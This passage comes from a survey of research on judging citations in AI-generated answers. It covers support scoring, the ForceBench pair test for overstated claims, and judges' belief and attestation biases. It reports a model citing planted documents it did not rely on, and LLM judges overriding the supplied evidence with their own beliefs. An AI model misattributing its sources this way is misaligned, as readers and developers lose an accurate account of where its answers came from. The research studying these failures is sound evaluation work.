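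The annotators' edits suggest that cases like the film script are uncommon. Only 1.3% of their decisions were to delete a relevant citation because a more helpful source existed. Adding missing evidence accounted for 11.3% and deleting misleading citations for 6.9%, and an ordinary support test is meant to catch both problems. The retrieved passages came from Wikipedia and web collections, and the 1.3% share of deletions in favor of a more helpful source could be higher where sources vary more in quality.

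CiteEval gives up some of the separation that Rashkin and colleagues wanted. A rating of 3 could mean weak support, a redundant citation or a poor source, and only the list of edits shows which. CiteEval still doesn't test whether a claim is true, since the best of ten retrieved passages can be wrong.

### Whether the model used the source

A passage can support a claim even if the model never relied on it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) calls a citation *correct* if the document supports the claim, and *faithful* only if the document was also among those retrieved and had a causal influence on the claim. If a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so, it may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced it from training and then looked for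 a document that agreed, and the answer and citation would look the same either way.

To look for the second pattern, the team gave questions and retrieved documents to Command-R+, a model built to give answers with citations. They took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, pasted it into a document that did not back the claim, and ran the question again. For a question about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, they added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model then cited that passage for its answer.

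They counted only the runs in which the same phrase appeared again in the answer. In those runs, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was unrelated to the question, 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

The paper's abstract describes this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which is too broad. The figure is the share of planted documents that one model cited, not a share of its ordinary citations. The experiment is also indirect evidence for the Berlin case, because the altered documents mostly did not support the claims and a good support test would have rejected those citations. The results show that the model often picks citations by matching words, and a model that does this will sometimes cite a supporting document it didn't use.

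How much this matters depends on what the citation is for. A reader who wants to check a claim needs a passage that supports it, however the model found that passage. Someone who wants to know why the model gave an answer, or whether it would change the answer if the document changed, needs faithfulness as well. Wallat and colleagues would rather have a model leave out the citation, or name its own memory as the source, than attach a document it didn't use. That would be more honest about where the answer came from, but the reader could lose a useful way to check it.

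### What a single label hides

The AIS instructions require a claim to be no stronger than its source. In one example, a system answers that the New York subway opened "in late 1904", but the passage gives only the year. The correct label is "not fully attributable" because of the word "late". The subway did open in October 1904, so the claim is true, but a support test should still reject it because the passage doesn't support "late".

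A judge given a strict definition may still fail to apply it to small differences, and an overall score can hide the failure. Suppose that 5 of the 100 claims in a benchmark fail only because their wording is slightly too strong. A judge that accepts all five and gets everything else right has an accuracy of 95%. So does a judge that catches all five but wrongly accepts five citations to irrelevant pages.

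The labels don't separate these failures either. Rashkin and colleagues chose yes-or-no questions to keep the task simple, but note that some uses may need finer measures. The table compares a claim whose cited passage is about something else with the claim that a treatment "will help" when the cited passage has only "may help".

| Labels | Passage on another subject | "Will help" cited to "may help" |
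|---|---|---|
| AIS | Not fully attributable | Not fully attributable |
| Yue and colleagues | Extrapolatory | Extrapolatory |
| Walden and colleagues | 0 | Somewhere between 0 and 1 |

The scale in the last row at least leaves room for a difference. But Walden and colleagues describe every score between 0 and 1 as meaning that the claim is probably partly true, with some evidence missing. That description suits a claim with several parts, such as that Vidya is an English chef with poor eyesight, because a passage might confirm the job but not the nationality. It doesn't suit "will help", which has no separate part that the passage confirms. A developer couldn't tell from a score of 0.6 whether the claim is too certain, too broad or missing a fact, or what wording the passage would support. Nor could the developer tell whether the word "will" had affected the score, since the judge might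 have given "may help" a 0.6 too.

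## The case for fixing the citation and strengthening the claim

The simplest way to find out whether the word "will" affected a judge's score for "will help" is to have it score "may help" too, with the same passage, and compare the results. This is a *pair test*, and ForceBench contains 229 of them. If e is the cited passage, the judge passes a test when

score(e, licensed claim) > score(e, stronger claim)

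Wang and colleagues built the benchmark to detect *citation laundering*, their term for a real and relevant citation that makes an overstated claim look justified. Such a claim passes a check that a citation exists, and usually also a check that the cited page is on the right subject.

### What the fixed passage rules out

Two cited answers can get different support scores because, for example, one system found better pages, wrote in a style the judge prefers, or answered an easier question. In a pair test, both claims share the same question, passage and subject, so any difference in score has to come from the wording. According to Wang and colleagues, the design also rules out truth in the world as an explanation. This holds for the answer key, which depends only on the passage, but a judge could still mark down the stronger claim for seeming false.

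They also argue that people and models disagree about absolute support labels because they differ in how much context they require, whereas a pair test requires only an ordering. There is good evidence for the first half of this argument. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had people and GPT-4o label citations from 45 systems as giving full, partial or no support. On the 6,742 citations that people judged from scratch, the two labels matched only 56% of the time. People chose "no support" 2,338 times and GPT-4o chose it 1,211 times. For example, one answer described Taylor Swift as becoming "less naive and more discerning" in her romantic choices, and the cited passage quoted a source who called her "way less naive". The human judge chose "no support" and GPT-4o chose "partial support", and neither label seems unreasonable.

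The evidence that ordering items is easier than scoring them comes from other subjects. *Comparative Separation* (2026) traces the idea to Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, from psychology, and to later work that found people more consistent when they compare two things than when they rate each one. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality both ways. When they rated items singly, one expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores at the ends of the five-point scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings and 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons, a modest gain. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), comparisons recovered the intended order of quality better than detailed scoring sheets did, and took a median of 1.9 minutes instead of 4.7.

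ForceBench gets only part of this benefit, because neither its annotators nor the models it tests compare two claims directly. The annotators had to make two absolute judgments, that the passage supports one claim and that it doesn't support the other. The models are given one claim at a time and aren't told that it belongs to a pair. A program then compares the claims by subtracting one score from the other. The design does tolerate judges with different standards. A lenient judge that scores the two claims 1 and 0.5 passes, and so does a strict judge that scores them 0.5 and 0.

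### When the order should be strict

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) sets out the principle behind such tests, which is that a piece of evidence supports a weaker version of a claim at least as well as a stronger one:

support(e, weaker claim) ≥ support(e, stronger claim)

"At least as well" allows for ties, which are sometimes correct. A passage that reads "the treatment will help" licenses both "may help" and "will help", and a passage about some other treatment licenses neither. ForceBench requires the licensed claim to score strictly higher, so it can only use passages that are strong enough for one claim but not the other.

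It also needs pairs in which one claim is clearly stronger than the other. Wang and colleagues describe the strength of a claim by five features, and count a claim as licensed if it doesn't go beyond the passage on any of them. Many pairs of claims can't be ranked under this definition. "The drug may help all patients" is broader than "the drug will help some children" but less certain, so neither is stronger overall. ForceBench avoids such cases by keeping the core of the claim the same and raising mainly one feature.

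### The precedent in health news

Researchers had already used a similar method to study exaggeration in the news. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities, and 668 news stories about the same research, with the journal articles behind them. They treated each article as the baseline without assuming that it was true.

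For studies that had found only a correlation, they rated the main claim on a seven-point scale. The two lowest points were for no statement at all and for a statement that there was no relation. The other five, with their examples, were:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Correlational | Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates. |
| Ambiguous | Drinking wine is linked to cancer risk. |
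| Conditionally causal | Drinking wine might increase cancer risk. |
| Can cause | Drinking wine can increase cancer risk. |
| Unconditionally causal | Drinking wine increases cancer risk. |

A press release or news story counted as exaggerated if its main claim was higher on the scale than the article's. By this measure, 33% of the press releases and 39% of the news stories were exaggerated. When the press release was exaggerated, 81% of news stories were too, compared with 18% when the press release kept to the article.

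Sumner and colleagues did not try to judge whether a stronger claim was scientifically justified, because they weren't experts in every field and experts disagree. They accepted that some articles might be too cautious, in which case a bolder press release could be right. ForceBench makes the same trade-off. People can apply the method without knowing the subject, but they can't tell from the result whether an overstatement misleads the reader or happens to be correct.

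Journalists and press officers wrote the exaggerations that Sumner and colleagues counted, so 33% is an estimate of how common they were. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, prepared the stronger claims in ForceBench for the test and chose passages suited to it, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often real systems overstate their sources.

### Five ways to strengthen a claim

The five features, which Wang and colleagues call axes, are relation, modality, scope, temporal validity and numeric specificity. The table shows one slightly shortened pair from the benchmark for each.

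| Axis | Wording in the passage | Licensed claim | Stronger claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | "associated with up to a 40 per cent risk" | Sodium valproate in pregnancy is associated with up to a 40% risk of neurodevelopmental disorders. | Sodium valproate in pregnancy results in up to a 40% risk of neurodevelopmental disorders. |
| Modality | "evidence that men may have been more susceptible" | Some evidence suggests that men may have been more susceptible to the plague of 1361–1362. | Men were more susceptible to the plague of 1361–1362. |
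| Scope | "convulsive status epilepticus in children" | A trial found levetiracetam no better than phenytoin for children with convulsive status epilepticus. | A trial found levetiracetam no better than phenytoin for patients with convulsive status epilepticus. |
| Temporal | "As of 2019, New Jersey has nine casinos" | As of 2019, New Jersey had nine casinos, all in Atlantic City. | There are currently nine casinos in Atlantic City. |
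| Numeric | "typically sits around 1.5 to 2.0" | Ebola's R0 typically sits around 1.5 to 2.0. | Ebola's R0 is 2.0. |

On the *relation* axis, a stronger claim turns an association, a mention or a risk into a cause, a proof or an obligation. On the *modality* axis, which concerns certainty, it drops a "may" or a condition. On the *scope* axis, it generalizes a finding about one group, place or version. In the example, a doctor who treats adults for status epilepticus (a prolonged seizure) could apply the result of a trial that included only children.

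*Temporal* pairs turn a dated or predicted fact into a current or timeless one, and *numeric* pairs turn a range or an approximation into an exact figure. R0 is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An R0 of 2.0 is the top of the passage's range, so someone using it to plan for an outbreak would expect faster spread than the source describes.

The word "stronger" fits some of these pairs better than others. If valproate results in a risk, then it is also associated with that risk, so the stronger claim contains the weaker one and the passage can't support the stronger claim better. In the casino pair, "currently nine" doesn't imply "nine as of 2019", because there could be nine casinos now and have been eight in 2019. The general principle about weaker claims therefore doesn't apply, and the order depends only on the passage supporting one claim and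 not the other. A judge should still get this pair right, but calling it a tie is a different kind of mistake from calling the valproate pair a tie.

### The valproate pair

Sodium valproate is a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. The cited passage describes an association between taking it in pregnancy and disorders in the child. The drug may not be the cause. For example, women who need it might have a more severe illness that itself affects the pregnancy. The passage doesn't rule this out, so it doesn't support the wording "results in".

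Medicines regulators accept that valproate is the cause. The UK regulator's *Valproate medicines (Epilim▼, Depakote▼)*, published in Drug Safety Update in April 2018, states that use in pregnancy "leads to" birth defects in 10 of every 100 babies, against a background rate of 2 to 3, and to neurodevelopmental disorders in about 30 to 40 of every 100 children. These figures are nearly the same as those in the ForceBench pair, but the verb is causal. The European Medicines Agency's *New measures to avoid valproate exposure in pregnancy endorsed* (2018) says it is "known" that the drug can cause malformations and developmental disorders. The FDA's *Valproate Anti-seizure Products Contraindicated for Migraine Prevention in Pregnant Women* (2013) also says the drug "can cause" lower IQ scores. It relied mainly on an observational study in which exposed six-year-olds scored 8 to 11 points lower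 on average than children exposed to other epilepsy drugs.

A benchmark that scores truth should therefore pass the causal claim, or something very close to it, while a judge on ForceBench should mark it down. Neither result is wrong. An answer could use "leads to" if it cited the 2018 bulletin, but not if it cited the ForceBench passage.

The wording can differ even between pages from a single regulator. In *Valproate reminder of current pregnancy prevention programme requirements*, the UK agency describes exposure in the womb as "associated with" malformations (11%) and neurodevelopmental disorders (30–40%). In its current guidance, *Valproate*, the agency reports neurodevelopmental conditions in about 5 in 100 children whose fathers took the drug before conception, but adds that it isn't clear whether valproate or other factors caused the increase. A judge that read every "associated with"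 as "causes" would get the risk to those children wrong.

Ordinary readers often take an association to be a cause, which is one objection to the answer key. In *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, Gershman and Ullman (2023) showed people statements such as "Themaglin is associated with an increased risk of Pneuben", with invented names so that nobody could know the facts. When asked which causes which, people named the first thing as the cause in 87% of answers. Most people still chose that direction when they could instead answer that some other factor explained the link. The "generic hearer" in the definition by Rashkin and colleagues might therefore accept "According to the passage, valproate results in the risk", and a judge that scores the two valproate claims equally would match how many people read the passage.

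The reply is that readers infer a cause even when a sentence reports only an association. A writer can follow "X is associated with Y" with "but other factors may explain this" without contradiction, as the guidance on fathers does in effect. After "X results in Y", the same addition would retract the claim. This difference seems enough to justify the answer key, but readers' tendency to infer a cause means careful wording protects them less than the benchmark's design might suggest.

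### How the team built the pairs

Wang and colleagues started from questions and cited passages in existing collections, including AttributionBench. They kept passages with a visible limit, such as a "may" or a date, and drafted a licensed claim and a stronger claim for each. Two research assistants then separately reviewed all 433 drafts. For each one, an assistant:

1. marked the shortest part of the passage that settles what it supports;
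2. decided whether that part supports the licensed claim;
3. checked that the stronger claim keeps the same subject, event and context;
4. decided whether the stronger claim goes beyond the passage on one main axis;
5. recorded the axis and the severity, and wrote a repair that restores the licensed wording.

Under the guidelines, they had to use only the passage and ignore whether a claim might be true. They could reject a draft or correct any part of it.

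To make sure the expected order was right, the assistants rejected a pair if the passage did not support the licensed claim, if it did support the stronger one, or if no part of it settled the question. To keep the difference between the claims small, they also rejected a pair if the claims were about different people, events or times, if several features changed and none was dominant, or if the stronger claim added an unrelated fact. For example, if the stronger valproate claim also gave the year when the drug first went on sale, a judge could mark it down because the year was missing from the passage, without noticing "results in". The assistants also rejected pairs that they could not judge without outside knowledge.

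Before they discussed their disagreements, the two assistants had a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 on whether to accept a pair, which is high for this kind of work. This may slightly overstate how well they would agree independently, because both had seen the same draft with its suggested answers. In the study by Thakur and colleagues, people matched GPT-4o's labels 72% of the time when they saw the label first and 56% when they didn't, although the two groups worked on different topics.

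In the final decisions, 283 pairs were accepted and 150 rejected. The team set aside 52 surplus relation pairs to keep the axes balanced. A last check removed two pairs whose stronger claims added unsupported facts, which left 229. The main results use 198 of these, with 39 or 40 for each axis. The assistants graded 32 of them as subtle shifts, 155 as clear and 11 as seriously misleading.

### The two measures

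The *monotonicity violation rate* (MVR) is the share of pairs that a judge gets wrong, and it counts a tie as wrong:

MVR = (pairs in which the stronger claim scores as high or higher) / (all pairs)

*Force sensitivity* (FS) is the average margin between the two claims:

FS = average of (score of licensed claim − score of stronger claim)

Lower is better for MVR and higher is better for FS. Suppose that a judge scores four pairs like this:

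| Pair | Licensed claim | Stronger claim | Violation | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | Yes | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | No | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | No | 1 |

Two of the four pairs are violations, so MVR is 0.5. The margins add up to 1.5, so FS is 1.5 / 4 = 0.375. If the judge lowered the stronger claim in pair B from 0.5 to 0, FS would rise to 0.5 and MVR would stay the same.

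Pairs A and C are both ties, but in A the judge fully accepted an overstated claim, while in C it found fault with a claim that the passage supports. MVR doesn't distinguish between these mistakes. Wang and colleagues grant that a judge that rejects both claims may be safer than one that accepts both, but a system can't use either judge to choose which wording to keep.

### Results

The team tested simple programs and four language models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash. The model figures combine all four, for a total of 792 judged pairs per prompt.

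| Judge | MVR | FS |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that a citation exists | 100% | 0 |
| Counts names shared with the passage | 36.4% | 0.066 |
| Counts words shared with the passage (token overlap) | 32.8% | 0.066 |
| Simpler hand-written rule | 29.8% | 0.156 |
| Hand-written rule for the five axes | 23.2% | 0.248 |
| Models, ordinary support prompt | 47.2% | 0.333 |
| Models, strength prompt that lists the axes | 24.5% | 0.754 |
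| Models, strength prompt without the axes | 24.5% | 0.753 |
| Models, prompt with irrelevant criteria | 50.9% | 0.480 |

Token overlap probably does as well as it does because a licensed claim tends to keep the passage's own words, such as "associated" or "may", and a stronger claim replaces them. The program doesn't take the meaning of the words into account, and its margins are tiny. The best hand-written rule starts from the same count and subtracts points when a claim drops a limit visible in the passage, for instance by changing "may" to "will" or a range to a single number. It has the lowest MVR of all, but Wang and colleagues wrote it with these five axes in mind, so it would probably do worse on other kinds of overstatement.

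The ordinary prompt asked the models whether the passage supports the claim. They could answer "fully supported" (1 point), "partially supported" (0.5), or "unsupported", "contradicted" or "irrelevant" (0). The strength prompt asked them to work out the strongest claim the passage warrants and decide whether the given claim is stronger. All the prompts told the models to use only the passage and no outside knowledge, but models do not always follow this instruction.

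Asking about strength cut MVR by almost half and improved the results for all four models. The prompt listed the five axes on which the claims differ, but the list doesn't explain the improvement. MVR was the same without it, when the models were asked only whether the passage licenses the claim exactly as worded. The models could evidently already recognize an overstated claim and only had to be told that overstatement mattered.

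The change of labels could also explain the gain. Under the strength prompts, a claim is either calibrated (1 point) or not (0), so a judge can't fall back on "partially supported". The prompt with irrelevant criteria used the same labels but told the models to focus on fluency, writing clarity, the authority of the source and similar qualities. MVR was 50.9%, slightly worse than with the ordinary prompt, which suggests that the new labels alone don't explain the gain. However, the irrelevant criteria may have distracted the models and hidden a benefit from the labels. An ordinary support question with the two-way labels and no extra criteria would have been a cleaner test.

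The labels do account for part of the rise in FS. With two-way scoring, every pair in the right order has a margin of 1, whereas under the ordinary prompt many have a margin of 0.5. FS was higher with the irrelevant criteria than with the ordinary prompt (0.480 against 0.333), even though the models put fewer pairs in the right order. The increase from 0.333 to 0.754 therefore exaggerates how much the models improved, and MVR is the better measure of improvement.

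### Differences between the axes

With the ordinary prompt, the models made the fewest errors on relation pairs. Wang and colleagues explain that the change from an association to a cause is often visible in a single word. Numeric, temporal and modality pairs were harder.

The best hand-written rule failed on 35.0% of numeric pairs and 43.6% of temporal ones. These figures and the overall rate imply that it failed on only about 13% of the rest. A rule can check for the word "may", but it is less reliable when a date elsewhere in the passage limits the claim.

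Some of the difference between axes may come from the size of the changes. Of the 32 pairs the assistants graded as subtle, 16 are numeric, 10 are temporal, and none are relation pairs. So the benchmark can't show whether judges find numbers and dates hard in themselves or would do equally badly on subtle changes from "associated with" to something slightly stronger.

### How much depends on ties

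Wang and colleagues count ties as violations because a tie gives no reason to prefer the licensed wording. This rule is sensible for a system that has to choose between two wordings, but it affects some judges much more than others, even among judges whose scores carry no information about strength. A judge that gave every claim a random score on a fine scale would almost never produce a tie, so its MVR would be about 50%. A judge that picked at random between two labels would tie half the time and get the order backwards a quarter of the time, so its MVR would be 75%.

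The paper doesn't break down the failures, but its published totals show how important ties are. With the strength prompt that lists the axes, the models failed on 194 of 792 pairs. Since scores could only be 0 or 1, FS is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in reverse order. The models put 598 pairs (0.755) in the right order, and FS is 0.754, so they reversed just one pair. The other 193 failures were ties or responses that the program couldn't read, which the team scored as ties. The same calculation for the irrelevant criteria gives 9 reversals and 394 ties.

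When the models had two labels, they failed because they gave both claims the same label, and they almost never preferred the overstated one. If ties were broken at random, the expected error rate would be 12.3% for the strength prompt and 26.0% for the irrelevant criteria, so the gap between these prompts would remain.

The comparison between models and simple programs is less secure. Under the same half-error rule, token overlap would have an error rate between 16.4% and 32.8%, depending on how many of its failures were ties. Models with the ordinary prompt would have a rate of at least 23.6%, but how much higher can't be determined from the totals. The figures of 47.2% and 32.8% are therefore not enough to conclude that language models are worse than word counting at recognising overstatement.

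A tie can also hide a preference that a judge would show if asked differently. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score chatbot answers one at a time from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values, and 59.8% of 7,000 pairs tied. When it saw both answers together and was asked which was better, only 3.9% tied. Among pairs that had tied when scored separately but had different reference scores, it picked the better answer 78.5% of the time. ForceBench's judges may also be able to order many of the pairs they tied, although Landesberg tested judgments of general quality rather than of citations.

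One way to check this without showing a judge both claims is to average all the scores a language model could give, weighted by the probability it assigns to each, instead of taking the most likely score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that such averages still carried information about which answer was better when the most likely scores tied. Running ForceBench this way would help to separate judges that don't detect the difference between "may" and "will" from judges that detect it but give both claims the same most likely score.

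Which of these matters to a developer depends on the use. A system that rewrites its own drafts can ask a judge which of two wordings the passage supports better, so it can use a preference that the judge's labels don't show. A filter on finished answers checks only the wording the system chose. If that wording is "will help" and the judge labels it fully supported, the overstatement reaches the reader, whatever score the judge would have given "may help".

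## How outside knowledge is mistaken for a citation failure

Instructions for judging citations usually forbid outside knowledge. ForceBench's prompts do, and so does the judge prompt in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study that checks clinical answers against quotations from medical guidelines. But a judge can't forget what it knows about a subject before reading a passage about it. If that knowledge affects the verdict, the result still looks like a finding about the citation, and readers can't detect the mistake from the score.

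### Wrongful rejection and wrongful acceptance

A judge may mark a claim unsupported because it believes the claim is false, even though the passage states it (a *wrongful rejection*). It may also mark a claim supported because it believes the claim is true, even though the passage doesn't support it (a *wrongful acceptance*). The table shows how a judge relying entirely on its own knowledge would grade the claims about the capital of Australia.

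| Claim | Cited page | Right verdict | Verdict from knowledge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital. | Names Canberra as the capital | Supported | Supported |
| Canberra is the capital. | Gives only Canberra's population | Unsupported | Supported |
| Sydney is the capital. | Wrongly names Sydney as the capital | Supported | Unsupported |
| Sydney is the capital. | Gives only Sydney's population | Unsupported | Unsupported |

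This judge gets the top and bottom rows right without reading the page, so it would score highly on a benchmark made up mostly of such claims.

The error in a support score depends on the mix of true and false claims. Suppose a set of answers contains 90 true claims, 60 of them supported by their citations, and 10 false claims, 5 of them supported. The correct support score is 65%. The judge in the table would report 90%, which is the share of claims that are true, because it wrongly accepts 30 unsupported true claims and wrongly rejects 5 supported false ones. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is probably realistic. Most of the AI Overviews that Oumi tested were correct, so a judge of such answers would evaluate far more true claims than false ones and have more chances to wrongly accept a claim than to wrongly reject one.

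The errors also change which systems look best. A system that writes correct answers from memory and attaches loosely related pages scores too high because the judge wrongly accepts its citations, while a system that reports its sources accurately loses points whenever a source contradicts what the judge model learned in training, even if that information is out of date. For example, a judge model trained before an election might reject an accurate report of who won it.

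Developers who trust these verdicts repair the wrong thing. If the judge rejects the claim about Sydney, a developer might look for a better citation or tell the model to follow its sources more closely, even though the model did follow its source and the source needs to change. If the judge wrongly accepts a claim, the developer does nothing, and readers get a link that doesn't help them check the claim. In training, wrongful acceptances reward a model for attaching irrelevant links to true claims, and wrongful rejections teach it to depart from any source that contradicts the judge.

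However, we can't tell from a wrong verdict alone what caused it. In *GroundedGEO* (2026), a study of search rankings, a judge given the evidence still passed many unsupported claims. The paper notes that the judge may have accepted whatever sounded plausible, but that the totals don't establish this. A judge that read the evidence carelessly could make the same errors.

An experimenter has to control the text to isolate the effect of outside knowledge. *FIDES* (2026) does this for models that write answers by fixing which passage is retrieved and editing it to contradict the model's prior knowledge, so a wrong answer can't be due to a bad search. Similar experiments on judges either make the text contradict the judge's prior knowledge or remove the evidence and check whether the verdict stays the same.

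### Belief bias in people

Psychologists found the same problem in people long before language models existed. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave people short arguments and asked whether the conclusion had to follow if the premises were true. One valid argument had a conclusion that is hard to believe: no nutritional things are inexpensive, some vitamin tablets are inexpensive, so some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. An invalid one had a believable conclusion: no addictive things are inexpensive, some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. (Those premises show only that some cigarettes are not addictive.)

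The table shows how often people accepted the conclusion, across three experiments.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Psychologists call this effect *belief bias*. People did pay attention to the logic, since they accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones whether or not the conclusion was believable. But believability raised acceptance by 33 percentage points for valid arguments and by 61 points for invalid ones. People were more prone to wrongful acceptance than to wrongful rejection.

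Syllogisms are harder than most citation checks, so belief bias may be weaker when someone only has to find a fact in a paragraph. It still matters for benchmarks of cited answers because their answer keys usually come from human annotators, and it may explain some of the faulty examples in FEVER.

### Attestation bias in early language models

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, looked for a similar effect in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. They gave each model a premise and asked whether a second statement, the hypothesis, followed from it. They also asked, without giving the premise, whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. If the model answered "true", they counted the hypothesis as *attested*, meaning that it was probably in the model's training data.

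McKenna and colleagues then replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one and kept the names. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas, but the altered premise, "George Bush resided in Texas", doesn't. The altered premises almost never implied the hypothesis, but LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to answer that they did when the models judged the hypothesis attested. McKenna and colleagues call this *attestation bias*, and it is a form of wrongful acceptance.

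The team checked the altered premises by hand and found that 9.6% happened to imply the hypothesis. Some of the answers counted as wrong were therefore right, but there is no obvious reason why this would happen more often with attested hypotheses.

Two further results suggest that the models were using memory. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the valid inferences in the original pairs, but only 55.3% after the names were replaced with other well-known names, which left the logic unchanged. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 85.0 on pairs where attestation pointed to the right answer and 10.8 on pairs where it pointed to the wrong one. Telling the models to ignore what they remembered made little difference.

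### Swapping the reference answer

In *Judging Against the Reference* (January 2026), Lee, Hwang and colleagues ran a similar test on models acting as judges. Many benchmarks give a judge a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and ask whether the candidate is correct according to the reference. The team replaced the reference answers with wrong ones and checked whether the judges still followed them.

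The team took 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ (science questions), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. They swapped the reference answers in two ways. A *random swap* uses another answer of the same general type from the same set, while a *plausible swap* uses a believable mistake written by GPT-5. For the question of who was named best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup, the original reference is Gianluigi Buffon, the random swap is Joyce John II, and the plausible swap is Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. The team kept only swaps that conflicted with what the judges believed.

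For each question, GPT-4o wrote one candidate with the original answer and another with the swapped answer. Every judge graded both candidates against both references. If the reference names Joyce John II, the candidate that names him is correct and the one that names Buffon is incorrect. A judge that gave every candidate the same verdict would be 50% accurate.

The 13 judges were three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models. With random swaps, every judge lost accuracy on all four question sets, usually the most on SciQ. The table gives results for six of them on SciQ with these swaps. The last two columns, which follow from the published accuracies, show how often the judge accepted each candidate when the reference was wrong. A perfect judge would score 100% in the first of these columns and 0% in the second.

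| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepts the answer that matches the swapped reference | Accepts the true answer that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% | 18.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 18.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 76.0% |
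| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |

GPT-4o accepted the two candidates about equally often, so its verdicts barely indicated whether an answer matched the reference. It rejected both most of the time, as if an answer had to match the reference and also be true. Across the study, the worst losses came from wrongly rejecting answers that matched the swapped reference.

The two small Qwen models have similar accuracy with swapped references but make opposite errors. The ordinary version rejects nearly every answer. The version trained to reason before answering accepts most answers that match the reference and most that are true, as if either were enough. GPT-5 does much better than both, but most of its errors on SciQ also come from accepting true answers that the reference contradicts.

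Plausible swaps did less damage, lowering GPT-4o's accuracy by 22.0 points on SciQ and by 8.4 to 13.0 points on the other sets. These figures are probably a better guide to citations than those from random swaps, because real pages contain believable mistakes much more often than absurd ones.

### Why belief seems to be the cause

The team also took questions that a judge had answered differently from the original reference and replaced the reference with the judge's own answer. The gap in accuracy between original and swapped references almost disappeared. The judges could therefore handle a changed reference and had trouble mainly when they disagreed with it.

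This test is weaker evidence than it appears. In this version, the original reference conflicts with the judge's answer, so a judge that always followed its beliefs should have done badly with the original references instead. But the gap stayed near zero, perhaps because the judges weren't very sure of these answers, most of which were presumably wrong.

Other results fit an explanation based on strength of belief. Accuracy fell more when the swapped answer was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and less on questions about fast-changing facts, where a model has less reason to be confident. Size alone didn't help, since on SciQ with random swaps accuracy fell by 42.3 points for Qwen-2.5-7B and 57.6 for Qwen-2.5-72B.

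Better prompts helped GPT-4o only partly. A prompt to rely only on the reference, not outside knowledge, cut its loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points with random swaps, but only from 22.0 to 20.2 with plausible ones. A prompt to reason step by step cut the loss from plausible swaps to 17.8 points but raised the loss from random swaps to 66.2. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which the reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the judge used its own knowledge instead of the reference. In one case, it reasoned that Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* should be Shere Khan and marked as incorrect the answer that matched the reference.

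### Why this is not quite a citation test

A citation judge also has to follow a text it may disagree with, but differences between the tasks could make the problem better or worse. The grading prompt in this study calls the reference the "gold target" and asks whether the answer is correct, so marking "Bing Russell" correct as Mowgli's enemy can seem like endorsing a falsehood. A citation judge can report what a page supports without agreeing with it. A reference answer is also usually a name or short phrase with no context, so a judge might take an absurd one for a data error. A cited passage provides some context, which might make it easier to follow.

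Checking whether two names match is among the simplest judging tasks. Deciding whether a paragraph supports a claim takes more interpretation, which gives a judge more opportunities to fill gaps with outside knowledge. Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to question answering and don't extend them to fact verification.

### Taking the evidence away

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to checking a citation. A model they call a verifier reads a claim and a numbered list of sentences, gives the claim one of FEVER's three labels, and cites the sentences behind its verdict. A program deletes those sentences, and the verifier tries again with what is left. The program repeats this for four rounds.

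A verifier that depends on the evidence should switch its verdict to "not enough information" when that evidence is removed, but some verifiers don't. One Llama model judged that the evidence supported the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, and cited a sentence that said so. After the program deleted that sentence, the model could keep its verdict and cite an unrelated sentence instead.

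The main measure is *immediate sensitivity*. If a₀ is the verifier's accuracy at the start and a₁ is the share of claims that still get their original correct label after the first deletion, then:

immediate sensitivity = 100 × (1 − a₁ / a₀)

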